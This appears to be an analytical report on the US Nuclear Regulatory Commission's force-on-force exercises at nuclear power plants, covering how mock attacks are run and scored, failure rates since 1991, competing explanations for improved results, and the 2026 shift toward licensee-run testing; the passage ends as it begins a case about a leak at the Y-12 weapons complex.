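# What passing a force-on-force exercise shows about the defense of a nuclear power plant

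## How a mock attack on a nuclear plant is run and judged

A force-on-force exercise is a mock armed attack on a nuclear power plant. A trained team plays the attackers and tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor's fuel cool, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides shoot blanks and laser beams. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has tested plants this way since 1991. The NRC runs the tests during force-on-force inspections, which are site visits that may include one or more exercises. The guards are a private force, and the company licensed to operate the plant, called the licensee, is responsible for them and for the plant's defense.

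US plants lose far fewer of these exercises today than they did in the 1990s. How much this shows about their security depends partly on details such as who writes the plan of attack and how much the guards must lose before the NRC records a failure.

### What the attackers are after

The attackers' aim is radiological sabotage, which means damaging the reactor core, or the used fuel stored under water in a pool, so severely that radiation might escape. Breaking one pump is rarely enough, because plants have backups, so the attackers need to knock out a combination of things called a target set. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines a target set as the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage, or drain the pool and expose the used fuel,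 "barring extraordinary actions by plant operations".

Because a target set is a minimum, the attackers have to eliminate every element of it. If one element survives, the fuel should too. Guards usually protect a target set by shooting the attackers, but the NRC judges the exercise by what happens to the set. The attackers still win if the guards kill all of them a minute after the last element is lost.

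Each licensee draws up its own list of target sets and uses it to build its protective strategy, which is the plant's plan for detecting, delaying and stopping attackers. NRC inspectors check a sample of the list because, according to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a strategy based on an incomplete list might not work. A mock attack is a poor way to find omissions, since inspectors learn little about an unlisted target set by staging an attack on a listed one.

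### The attacker that a plant must be able to stop

Real attackers could come in any strength, so the NRC defines the attacker that a plant must be able to defend against, called the design basis threat. Its rules have included such a definition since 1979. The public version is in *Purpose and scope*, the opening section of the security rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to target. They may attack by force, stealth or deception, in one group or several, through one entry point or many. They may have help from an insider, who might only pass on information or might disable alarms and join the fighting. They carry explosives, incapacitating agents and automatic weapons with silencers, and may use land or water vehicles, including vehicle bombs. The threat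 also includes a cyber attack. The public version does not give the number of attackers or mention aircraft.

The definition sets the minimum that a licensee must prepare for. It also limits what the mock attackers may bring, because a licensee can object to any scenario that goes beyond it.

### From planning week to critique

The detailed inspection procedure is not public, but the NRC staff outlined it for the agency's commissioners in February 2026. They said an NRC-run inspection takes two weeks on site, with a gap in the middle. The licensee knows the dates beforehand, if only because it needs enough officers for two guard forces, one to take part in the exercise and one to keep protecting the plant.

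Inspectors first visit the plant for a planning week, when they tour the site, study the protective strategy, and note how many defenders there are and where they take up position. They then hold tabletop drills, which use a mock-up of the plant to play through a series of attacks and the response of local, state and federal police. The inspectors use the drills, the tours and earlier inspection reports to identify possible weaknesses in the defense, and they write attack scenarios to test them.

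Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, help write the attack scenarios. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, they also advise the team that plays the attackers, help inspectors evaluate the guards, and provide an independent evaluation of the attackers' performance. "Independent" presumably means independent of the industry, since the advisers have helped plan the attack.

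At the end of planning week, the inspectors give their scenarios to the mock adversary force, the trained team that will carry them out. The team turns each scenario into a detailed mission narrative. The inspectors approve the narrative and pass it to the licensee, which needs it to schedule events and the referees' duties. Some of the licensee's staff therefore know the plan of attack well in advance, and the exercise depends on their keeping it from the guards who will take part.

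The second visit takes place two weeks after the first. The NRC will extend this gap to three weeks from 2027, following feedback from outside the agency. The mock attackers use the time to rehearse. The licensee works out how to simulate actions that cannot be performed for real, and it may challenge parts of a scenario that it considers unrealistic, lacking in detail or beyond the design basis threat.

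During exercise week, the regular guard force stays on duty and takes no part, while the second force defends the plant against the mock attackers. Both sides wear the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, which soldiers use in training. When a weapon fires a blank, it also sends out a laser pulse, and sensors worn by the target register a hit. The NRC supplies the equipment through the Department of Energy, which developed the standard for testing and calibrating it. NRC staff once looked into letting licensees use their own equipment, but found that it varied too much in safety and capability. They dropped the idea when the industry made clear that it preferred the NRC's equipment.

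Lasers cannot blow open a door or wreck a pump, so the exercise relies on simulation and on controllers, the referees who keep order and rule on what has happened. Mistakes by controllers can completely spoil a result. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC staff acknowledged that simulations and time-outs can also skew performance. The NRC describes the exercises as the most realistic evaluation of a guard force short of an actual attack, which is probably right, but they still differ considerably from one.

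After the mock attack, the licensee critiques its own performance, and inspectors evaluate that critique along with the exercise. The licensee must enter any deficiencies in its corrective-action program. If a weakness is significant, it puts temporary measures in place while it works on a permanent fix. Inspectors' observations have led licensees to improve how guards move and identify targets, so that they are less likely to shoot one another.

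### Who plays the attackers

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, plant operators assembled mock attackers of varying quality from their own guards, other companies' guards and state police officers, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Today's teams train to NRC standards for fitness, tactics and marksmanship, but they still come from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one of the two teams in use, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. Since 2019 the commissioners have also allowed licensees to set up their own teams, with NRC approval.

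The industry manages the attacking team, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. To address this, the NRC writes the scenarios, supplies the laser gear, and has its inspectors and the special-operations advisers supervise the team. Outsiders can check very little of how well this works because the law protects the details of the inspections from disclosure.

The last of those safeguards has already been weakened. The commissioners agreed in April 2026 to give licensees a larger role in scenario development, and a new inspection procedure took effect on July 1. Under the staff's proposal, a licensee can choose to write the scenario, the mission narrative and the controllers' schedule. The NRC picks the target sets, the directions of attack and the features of the design basis threat to test, and it reviews and approves the result. The staff expected most licensees, perhaps all, to choose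 to write the scenario. The older procedure took a nominal 393 hours of inspection. The staff estimated that an inspection with one exercise would now take about 112 hours if the licensee writes the scenario and about 176 if the NRC does.

### What counts as a win

The NRC has used four labels for the outcome of an exercise. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary target set with three elements.

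| Label | What happened | Elements left out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set from simulated destruction or compromise | Three |
| Marginal | The attackers took out part of the set before the guards neutralized them, but never the whole set | One or two |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed or compromised every element of the set | None |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly distorted the exercise so badly that inspectors could not determine the outcome | Any number |

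The indeterminate label covers broken equipment and confused referees, and also applies when guards beat the attackers by a method that the protective strategy did not provide for or that conflicts with their training. The NRC wants to know whether the plant's plan works, and a win achieved without the plan is weak evidence of that, even if the guards improvised well.

The NRC's own documents differ on how many labels there are. The staff's February 2026 paper lists effective, ineffective and indeterminate, while the NRC report on 2025 also uses marginal and records one marginal exercise for that year. Under the February definitions, an exercise is ineffective only if the attackers take the complete target set, so a partial loss cannot be ineffective. But it is awkward to say that the guards "successfully protected" a target set when they lost two-thirds of it, so anyone who counts failures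 has to decide how to classify such a case.

The two documents also define success differently. In the February paper, an exercise is effective if the strategy protected the target set. In the report to Congress, it is effective if the licensee carried out its strategy effectively, in line with its approved plans and the NRC's requirements. Judging the defense by its outcome will usually give the same answer as judging it by its conduct, but the first definition makes published results easier to interpret because it specifies what the attackers had to achieve.

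An ineffective exercise has had modest regulatory consequences. The NRC treated it as a deficiency in the licensee's performance, and every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a Green finding, the agency's lowest grade, meaning very low safety or security significance. The labels are being phased out, according to an NRC official cited in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

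### How often, and who runs the exercise

Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to evaluate at least once every three years whether a plant's guards can defend it against the design basis threat, and the evaluation must include force-on-force exercises. The NRC ran three exercises per inspection until 2014, then two through 2025. Since the eighth three-year cycle began in January 2026, it has run one exercise at each plant and observed another run by the licensee. After the cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe a single licensee-run exercise at each plant, under a decision recorded in its *Staff Requirements* (2026).

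Every plant must already hold a licensee-run exercise each year, and NRC inspectors have observed some of these since 2014. They lack the three protections against conflicts of interest that the NRC has relied on in its own exercises: separately supervised attackers, standardized laser gear and NRC control of the scenario. An agency official told Nuclear News that the NRC will still choose the target after the change. The commissioners have asked the staff for a transition plan by June 2028 that addresses the loss of the NRC's equipment and of the current mock adversary forces.

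It is debatable whether the NRC satisfies the 2005 law by observing exercises that licensees run on themselves. Lyman (2026) calls this arrangement "legally dubious" in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for tougher security. Congress told the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" that include exercises, but did not specify who must stage the exercises. The law also requires the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the result. A licensee-run exercise is harder to reconcile with that requirement, although Congress let the Commission decide how much mitigation is necessary.

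## The failure record since 1991 and three ways to read it

The NRC tested 57 plants in the 1990s, and 27 of them (47%) failed. In 2025, guards lost 2 of the 33 exercises held (6%). The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts plants and the second counts exercises. But the failure rate has fallen a lot on any reasonable count, and the disagreement is about why it fell.

### The results year by year

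Federal law requires the NRC to tell Congress each year how the exercises went. The public versions of these reports, such as the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2017), give national totals but do not name the plants that lost. The table below covers the 1990s program and each year from 2012 except 2013. "Exercises" means exercises that took place, and a dash marks a missing figure.

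| Year | Inspections | Exercises | Effective | Ineffective | Marginal | Indeterminate | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 57 plants | – | – | 27 plants failed | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 23 | – | – | 1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| 2014 | 23 | – | – | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 2015 | 22 | – | – | – | – | 4 | – |
| 2016 | 21 | 40 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2017 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 21 | 41 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
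| 2019 | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | – | – | – | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 19 | 19 (disputable) | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| 2022 | 20 | 34 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | 18 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 33 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The NRC's reports on 2012 and 2014 do not give the number of ineffective exercises, so for those years the table gives the number of complete target sets that the attackers destroyed. The inspection count for 2015 comes from a trade-press article, *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings* (Tabirian, 2016). In most years the totals include one inspection at a facility that processes highly enriched uranium, where guards face similar exercises but must also prevent theft.

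The figures for 2021, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, are inconsistent. The NRC lists 19 outcomes, one for each inspection, but it also says that six of those inspections used limited drills that it did not score, twelve had one exercise each, and one had two. Guards therefore lost one of 14 exercises. The 2022 figures have smaller problems. Two of the 20 inspections used unscored drills, and the published total may leave out a third indeterminate exercise, at a uranium facility.

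The years 2016 to 2018 and 2022 to 2025 have full figures and mostly normal exercises. Guards lost 8 of the 259 exercises in those seven years (3%) and won 237 (92%). The other 14 were marginal or indeterminate, so the success rate depends on how one counts them.

### Counting exercises or counting inspections

According to the NRC's report on 2018, guards lost one of the 41 exercises held during that year's 21 inspections. A defender of the program can call this a 98% success rate, but a critic can count by inspection and get a 5% failure rate. The NRC also counted by inspection in its report on 2022, which put the frequency of ineffective exercises at "once or twice per 20 inspections", or 5% to 10%.

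Whether losses are counted per exercise or per inspection matters more in a bad year. The two losses in 2025 were 6% of exercises. If they happened at different sites, they affected 11% of inspections, but it is not clear from the public report whether they did. According to the report, both led to Green findings. The NRC gives color grades only to power plants, so neither loss was at the uranium facility inspected that year. Excluding that facility, the NRC inspected 17 plants, and as many as 12% of them lost an exercise.

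Both denominators are legitimate. The share of exercises lost estimates how often guards lose the kind of mock attack the NRC stages. The share of inspections with a loss is closer to the share of plants where inspectors found a way through. For that second measure, it would be odd to let a win cancel a loss in the same inspection, since real attackers would choose the plan that works.

The 47% failure rate from the 1990s is a share of plants, so the modern rate should be one too. The nearest equivalent is a full triennial cycle, in which the NRC visits almost every plant once. The NRC's report on 2023 and the two that followed list 53 inspections at power plants and three ineffective exercises. At most 6% of those inspections included a loss, so the rate has fallen about eightfold since the 1990s. Guards lost 3% of the individual exercises in that cycle, but comparing that figure with 47%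 would exaggerate the fall to about sixteenfold, because it would compare exercises with plants.

The share of inspections that include a loss also depends on the number of exercises per inspection. If guards have a 3% chance of losing any given exercise and the results are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 9% with three exercises, 6% with two, and 3% with one. If the NRC counts only its own exercises, its move from two per inspection to one in 2026 should therefore halve the share of inspections with a loss, even if no guard force improves.

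The NRC recorded no ineffective exercises in 2024, but it could not determine the outcome of 4 out of 38. The guards' success rate was therefore 100% if these indeterminate exercises are excluded and 89% if they are included. Indeterminate exercises were more common in the early years of the current program. The NRC's *Analysis of Indeterminate Exercise Outcomes* lists four or five a year from 2006 to 2010, and between zero and four a year from 2011 to 2018. Most of them resulted from poor control by the referees, long safety stops or equipment trouble.

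Not all of these indeterminate exercises were hidden losses. In 2014, for instance, a guard stopped the attackers, but the NRC objected because the plant had planned and practiced the guard's position without writing it into its protective strategy. Leaving indeterminate exercises out of the calculation is defensible, but readers should know how many there were.

Cancelled exercises raise less suspicion. Of the 27 in the table, 18 date from 2021, when full exercises were replaced or cut back as a pandemic precaution. Bad weather stopped most of the others, and a lapse in government funding stopped one in 2025. But cancellations give a plant fewer chances to lose. Under the rules in force in 2017, NRC managers could accept one exercise instead of two if the guards had won it without significant problems.

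### A large fall, then a flat line

The failure rate dropped steeply between the 1990s program and the one the NRC has run since about 2005. Within the current program, the number of failures has hardly changed. From 2018 to 2025 the yearly counts were 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2, an average of one a year. The zero for 2020 deserves little weight, because the NRC suspended the inspections in March and used unscored drills for the rest of the year.

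Although the count of losses has been steady, the loss rate per exercise may have risen. In 2012 the NRC carried out 23 inspections, usually with three exercises each, although the third could be an unscored training exercise. That implies between 46 and 67 scored exercises, in which the attackers destroyed one complete target set. In 2025 they destroyed two in 33 exercises. With so few losses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

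Some changes between the two eras should have made the exercises harder for plants to win. The NRC toughened the design basis threat in 2003, laser equipment made it harder to dispute who had shot whom, and the mock attackers became fitter and better trained. If nothing else had changed, plants should have failed more often. Beating today's mock attackers is probably harder than beating those of the 1990s.

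Other changes should have helped the defenders. After the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered licensees to strengthen their security in several areas, and in 2009 it wrote similar requirements into its general rules. It also began testing plants every three years instead of about every eight. More frequent tests give a licensee more chances to find and fix weaknesses, but they also give guards more practice at being tested, so the fall in failures could reflect better security or just more familiarity with the exercises.

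Licensees still know the inspection dates in advance, as they did in the 1990s, and the notice has become longer. Until 2016 a licensee learned of an inspection 9 to 15 months ahead, and the commissioners then approved a change to 24 months. The staff argued that the extra time would reduce disruption without harming the integrity of the inspections.

The number of inspection findings changed differently from the number of losses. A finding is a deficiency that inspectors record, whether or not the plant lost an exercise. Force-on-force inspections produced 23 findings in 2012, 22 in 2014 and 20 in 2016, but only 9 in 2017 and 2 in 2021. The NRC said the number fell because licensees' security programs had matured and inspectors had increasingly taken a "risk-informed approach", concentrating on the problems that matter most. For 2021, it added that the pandemic had shortened visits and reduced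 the number of exercises.

The NRC's two main reasons for the drop in findings are that programs matured, which would leave fewer problems to find, and that inspectors narrowed their attention, which may have led them to record fewer of the problems that were there. The second is hard to dismiss because the NRC's report on 2017 shows that the sharpest drop coincided with a revised inspection procedure and a new estimate of the resources an inspection needed. Findings then rose to 10 in 2024, a year in which guards lost no exercises. The number of findings is therefore a poor guide to whether plants have become harder to attack. The number of lost exercises is a better one, though the count is small.

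### Three explanations for the passes

One explanation is that plants are better defended. Licensees have changed their sites in response to the exercises, some even after winning. A licensee might add fences, gates or locks if attackers moved through the site too quickly, or cameras, sensors or lighting farther out if guards noticed them too late. Some licensees have hired more guards. Most of these measures would also hinder a real attacker, including one whose plan nobody at the plant had considered. If this explanation is right, guards should go on winning when they face unfamiliar scenarios.

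Another explanation is that guards have learned the test. They know within a few days when the attack will come, and they can expect one of a small number of teams, operating under rules the guards have practiced. A guard force could become very good at this without becoming much better at stopping a surprise attack. If this explanation is right, results should get worse when the warning is shorter, the attackers come from outside the industry, or the format changes in some other way, even if the attackers are no stronger.

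The last explanation is that the mock attackers are too limited. Their numbers, weapons and tactics stay within the design basis threat, and a licensee can build its defense to beat that attacker. It may then win nearly every exercise and still be unprepared for a larger or better equipped group. If this explanation is right, results should worsen when the mock attackers gain new capabilities.

The readings make different predictions about two kinds of change to the exercise:

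| Reading | Unfamiliar format or scenario, same capabilities | Familiar format, added capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plants are better defended | Guards still win | Guards lose more often, but only as the attackers become much stronger |
| Guards have learned the test | Guards lose more often | Depends on how far the attack departs from what they have practiced |
| The mock attackers are too limited | Guards still win | Guards lose much more often |

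More passes under the same conditions would not show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict them. The long flat period is good evidence that plants can repeatedly beat this attacker in this kind of exercise, but it does not show what would happen in another kind.

The timing of the fall in the failure rate is a little more helpful. Limits on the mock attackers cannot easily explain the fall by themselves, because the NRC already used a defined attacker, and a weaker one, in the 1990s, and plants still failed almost half the time. The limits could explain the fall only if they became tighter relative to the defenses, perhaps because licensees learned exactly what they had to beat. Advance notice cannot easily explain it alone either, since plants also had it in the 1990s. But guards who faced a test every eight years had little opportunity to learn it, and the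 three-year cycle gave them much more. Both better defenses and practice at the test therefore fit the timing.

They can also both be true. A licensee might add a fence that would slow any attacker and also train its guards on scenarios likely to appear in the next exercise. Under the limited-attacker reading, too, plants may be much harder to attack than in the 1990s, but that does not protect them from an attacker beyond the design basis threat. The practical dispute is over how much of the fall each explanation accounts for, and how far the results extend to attacks that the NRC does not stage.

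The pandemic could have shown whether a substantial change of format affects results, but the NRC gave no outcome for the limited drills, in which plants could use their own laser equipment and attackers from their own site or company instead of the usual ones. The 14 full exercises in 2021 used as few people as possible, and guards lost one. In 2022, when most plants returned to the normal procedure, guards lost two. Those two losses are weak evidence that guards were out of practice, because they also lost two in 2025, after three years of normal exercises.

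The changes that began in 2026 will not show which of the three explanations is right either. They change the format by giving licensees more control over the scenario, which should make the exercises more familiar to the defenders. We would then expect a low failure rate whether guards had learned the test or plants were well defended. A jump in losses would be more informative, because none of the three explanations predicts it. But the NRC is phasing out the outcome labels, so the results for 2025 may be among the last that anyone can compare with earlier years.

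## The case that plants really are better defended

The NRC and the nuclear industry say plants fail fewer exercises because they are harder to attack. They can point out that plants now do better on a harder test, since the 2003 revision of the design basis threat added attackers, lengthened the list of weapons and equipment, and increased the size of the vehicle bomb.

Lyman, a critic who thinks the NRC is dangerously undermining plant security, agrees that performance has "improved significantly" since the 1990s. But Lyman says plants became only "somewhat better prepared" for ground assaults for a few years, before the NRC gave in to industry pressure and undid some of the improvement.

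### What plants built after 2001

Specific security measures contributed to the improvement. Wells (2004), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the NRC sent licensees more than 60 security advisories between September 2001 and March 2003. In response to these advisories and later orders, licensees hired guards, added barriers and patrols, and restricted access. In January 2003 the NRC also banned temporary clearances, which had let short-term workers into sensitive areas before their background checks were complete.

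The tougher design basis threat then required another round of work. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) cites an industry survey that put total spending on security improvements at over $1.2 billion by June 2004, or about $18 million for each of the country's 65 sites. GAO staff visited four sites and sorted the changes by whether they helped guards detect, delay or respond to attackers.

These three functions matter because guards must be in position before the attackers reach the last element of a target set, and they start moving only when someone notices the attack. Suppose the attackers need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to their last target, and the guards need four minutes to reach their posts. If a camera detects the attackers after one minute, the guards are in position with three minutes to spare. If nobody notices the attackers for five minutes, the guards arrive a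 minute too late.

Earlier detection gives the guards more time to respond. All four sites added cameras and random patrols to their outer grounds. These areas contain little worth attacking, but attackers would probably have to cross them. One site also installed a second line of intrusion sensors there, although the NRC required sensors only at the inner perimeter.

To delay attackers, the sites fenced the buildings that house the reactor and other vital equipment, blocked some entrances, and placed obstacles inside. A fence gives the defenders no extra time if the attackers get past it before anyone sees them, so the inner barriers are more useful when there are cameras farther out.

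To help guards respond to an attack, the sites built bullet-resistant positions with gun ports, so that guards could shoot without exposing themselves. They also put more guards on every shift and trained them more. Three of the four sites had more guards on duty than the NRC's minimum for responding to an attack.

A bomb does less damage from farther away, so the sites kept their existing ring of vehicle barriers and built a second one farther out. Most sites used large blocks of reinforced concrete, and one used boulders weighing up to seven tons. The barriers also force vehicles toward entrances where guards can search them.

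Barriers such as seven-ton boulders are better evidence of real improvement than the pass rate, because they stop trucks even in attacks that don't follow an NRC scenario. Guards could have raised the pass rate just by practicing for the test.

But GAO looked only at the equipment and did not test how well the defenses worked. It also warned against generalizing from four sites. In one guard post, its security experts found that curtains hung to reduce glare also blocked the view, and that video equipment blocked several gun ports. GAO also noted that plants had designed their security around the design basis threat, so their ability to stop a real attack depends on how closely the attack resembles that threat.

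### The site that spent $37 million

GAO staff also observed exercises that revealed a weak defense and led to its repair. The site, which GAO did not name, had much the same equipment as the others: intrusion sensors with cameras, bullet-resistant positions, and a vehicle barrier made of concrete blocks and boulders. The NRC ran three attack scenarios there. In all three, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area (the access-controlled zone around the plant's main buildings), and in two they reached their targets.

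It was unclear whether the guards lost those two exercises, because they might have shot the attackers first. The site had trouble with the laser equipment, and its controllers were volunteers from the plant's staff with no background in security. The NRC said it could not validate the site's protective strategy in the two scenarios, and GAO called the site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable".

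Part of the trouble was that guards were slow to detect the attackers and work out what they were doing. They also made a tactical mistake in two of the scenarios. Guards in the outer positions assumed that there were no more attackers than the design basis threat includes, so once they had counted that many, they left their posts and moved inside. Those posts covered a gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter, and an additional attacker would have found it open.

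The NRC made the licensee install more equipment immediately, and inspectors stayed on site until it was in place. They also decided to return for a second inspection. The licensee told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security in the six months between the two inspections. That was about twice what the average site had spent in the almost three years after the September 11 attacks.

The licensee raised guard posts that had stood at ground level so that guards could see farther and have more chances to shoot. It demolished several buildings that attackers could have hidden behind and widened the gap between the vehicle barrier and the protected area in one part of the site. Inside, it stationed more guards near the vital equipment, added cameras and built new firing positions. After the second inspection, the NRC concluded that the site had adequately defended itself against an attack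 within the design basis threat.

This is strong evidence that exercises can lead to real repairs. The site's defenses had looked impressive until a mock attack showed how badly they worked together. Most of the changes would also hinder a real attacker, who would have fewer buildings to hide behind and more guards to get past.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the repairs. The second inspection made better use of the laser equipment, so the NRC was better able to reach a verdict. The licensee also knew that the inspectors were returning and what had worried them the first time. GAO does not report whether the guards stopped counting attackers. With more guards inside, those in the outer posts may have had less reason to leave, but that is a guess.

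The case also shows that the count of failures can be a poor measure of an exercise's value. The two disputed exercises were probably indeterminate under the NRC's later definitions. If so, an inspection that prompted $37 million of repairs would have added nothing to that count.

Other repairs were much cheaper. At another site, attackers destroyed three of their four target components because too little stood in their way. The licensee agreed to put delay locks on doors and move some of its guards. The second inspection at the $37 million site was successful, but the lasers showed that several guards had fired at attackers who were out of range. The NRC advised the licensee to train guards not to waste ammunition this way.

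### What exercises find that documents miss

The NRC had already checked plants in other ways. By December 2003 its inspectors had found every plant in compliance with the main security order issued after September 11, and in 2004 the agency reviewed a new security plan for each site. Wells warned that this was "largely a paper review", done in a hurry by staff who generally did not visit the plants. The 12 draft plans GAO had read, out of 65, relied heavily on a template and often left out where guards would be stationed, how they would move to their defensive positions and how long that would take. Without those details, a reviewer cannot tell whether the guards would be in position in time to stop the attackers.

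In February 2026, NRC staff wrote to the commissioners that licensees' security programs "have matured" over the past two decades, that plants have made substantial improvements, and that inspectors find fewer weaknesses than they used to. The staff still valued exercises because they reveal weaknesses that are "not readily observable" in security plans and other documents. Guards continue to lose some exercises despite many earlier inspections.

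As a security program matures, licensees fix the faults that are easy to see. Those that remain are more likely to be faults of timing and coordination, which show up only when guards, equipment and buildings have to work together under pressure. At the $37 million site, for example, guards left their posts, and even a security plan that assigned them to the right positions could not have shown whether they would stay there.

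Exercises cannot replace ordinary inspections, which find other kinds of fault. At one site, inspectors asked for documents showing how far the inner vehicle barrier had to be from the plant, and the licensee could not produce them. When the licensee measured the distance, it found that the barrier was too close to at least two structures. A mock attack with lasers and blanks might never have revealed this.

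### From good results to less testing

The industry goes further and concludes that the NRC no longer needs to run exercises itself. The fullest version of the argument is in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). Licensees already hold their own exercises, which the NRC evaluates. According to the institute, the NRC's separate exercises take up thousands of hours of staff time, force licensees to double their security staff temporarily, and go beyond the legal standard of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The institute says that licensee-run exercises, with NRC oversight and independent attacking teams, would uncover the same vulnerabilities.

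This is mainly an argument about duplication and cost. Good results play a smaller part, although the preface cites "decades of high performance" as proof of the industry's commitment to safety. The institute was more direct in 2025 slides that the NRC has published, where it asked for "credit for licensee performance" during force-on-force inspections. It seems to reason that a licensee with a good record has earned lighter oversight.

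The commissioners gave the industry most of what it wanted. In March 2025 the institute had asked only that licensees be allowed to write the scenarios, but by July it wanted NRC-run exercises to end. In April 2026 the commissioners let licensees write the scenarios immediately and decided to end NRC-run exercises when the current triennial cycle finishes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) cites 25 years of agency experience to justify the wider changes to security inspections, and says the new program will keep the same basic goals with about half the resources.

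An agency with limited staff has good reason to spend less time on strong performers. But plants earned their good results in force-on-force exercises while expecting the NRC to test them every three years, so those results cannot show how well plants would do if they did not expect the tests. The licensee in GAO's case spent its $37 million after NRC inspectors refused to accept its defense and said they would return.

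Critics reply that guards still lose some exercises. Lyman puts the share of plants that fail at 5% to 10% a year and concludes that a robust testing program is still necessary. *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), a statement the Union of Concerned Scientists issued three days after the decision became public, stresses that the inspections are independent. The NRC staff drew a more cautious conclusion than the industry from the record of improvement. They recommended two NRC-run exercises per inspection, and Lyman points out that they did not offer the commissioners the option of ending them.

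The industry also wanted to run its own exercises before its results were good. By Lyman's account, the NRC closed its original testing program in 1998 under pressure from an industry embarrassed by its failures, then restored it after dissenting staff went to the press. The institute then proposed that licensees run the exercises while the NRC observed. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's testing team, called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". The NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the September 11 attacks occurred. This history does not refute the industry's present argument, and a 1999 NRC staff paper also favored licensee-led evaluations. But it suggests that good results are not the main reason for the request, since the industry made much the same request when plants were failing almost half the time.

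Continued failures do not show that NRC-run exercises are still needed either. No guard force will win every time, so if any loss justified the exercises, the NRC could never stop running them. The more important question is whether inspectors watching a licensee-run exercise would have found the same weaknesses. The NRC's figures for 2025 give the industry some support. At power plants, inspectors completed the procedure for NRC-run exercises 18 times and recorded five findings. They completed the procedure that includes watching licensee-run exercises 22 times and recorded six. The rates are almost identical, but the second procedure also covers security plans and training records, so some of its findings may have had nothing to do with an exercise. The NRC reported outcomes only for its own exercises.

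The current triennial cycle could provide a better comparison, since each plant is due to have one of its own exercises and one of the NRC's. If plants that do well in their own exercises also do well in the NRC's, the industry's case will be much stronger. The NRC commissioners have asked the staff to draw on experience with both kinds in planning the transition, and to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly. Both tasks will be harder without the outcome labels. The comparison will also be less revealing if, as the staff expect, most licensees choose to write the scenarios for the NRC's exercises too.

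## The case that guards have learned the test

Guard forces at US nuclear plants get a lot of practice at force-on-force exercises, so they have very likely become better at them. It is less clear how much of that improvement would help against real attackers.

Some of the skills guards practice for exercises, such as shooting accurately, reaching their posts quickly and reporting clearly over the radio, should help them against any attacker. Other habits work only in an exercise. The guards at GAO's $37 million site left their posts after counting the expected number of attackers, but a real attack could involve more.

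Guards may also know something about the particular attack they are about to face, because someone told them or they saw the preparations. This knowledge is not a skill, and even a badly trained force might win if it knew which wall the attackers would come through.

Guards may get into position sooner because of general skill, skill at the test or foreknowledge, and inspectors record the same win in each case. To tell these apart, the NRC would have to change the exercise without making the attackers stronger. Suppose a group of plants wins 95% of its exercises. The NRC could replace each scenario at the last minute with an equally hard one that nobody at the plant had seen. If the plants then won only 80%, foreknowledge had probably been helping them. The NRC could also change what guards have come to expect, such as the hour of the attack and the attackers' usual moves. A further drop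 would suggest that guards had been relying on skill at the test. Wins after both changes would be due more to general skill and solid defenses.

The NRC has published no results from an experiment like this, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it concerns advance knowledge of the exercise, because people sometimes witness leaks.

### Lapses at power plants

GAO staff watched three force-on-force inspections soon after the NRC relaunched the program in late 2004, and at two of them they saw lapses that could have given away the attackers' plan. There is a safety walk around the site before every exercise. During one of these walks, a plant employee made motions that may have shown guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position inside the protected area before the start, which was a clue to their route.

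GAO also noted that many people knew each scenario. All of them had signed nondisclosure forms, but each additional person increased the chance that a detail would slip out.

GAO did not establish that any guard used this information. Some of the risk is hard to remove because the safety walks are necessary and the attackers need a starting point. NRC officials told GAO that they had revised the procedures for the walks and instructed inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge.

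Guards could learn other things without any leak. In every exercise that GAO observed, the NRC kept to the same schedule of daytime and nighttime attacks, and the attackers usually moved soon after the agreed exercise period began, so guards could guess roughly when to expect them. Staff from other plants came to watch and could use what they learned to prepare for their own inspections. The NRC replied that the attackers sometimes wait longer to keep guards uncertain.

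### Four wins at a weapons site

The best-documented leak happened at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. The case shows how a leak can happen and how easily it could go unnoticed. It isn't evidence of how often leaks occur at power plants, because the Department of Energy (DOE) oversees security at Y-12 and tests its guards under different rules from the NRC's.

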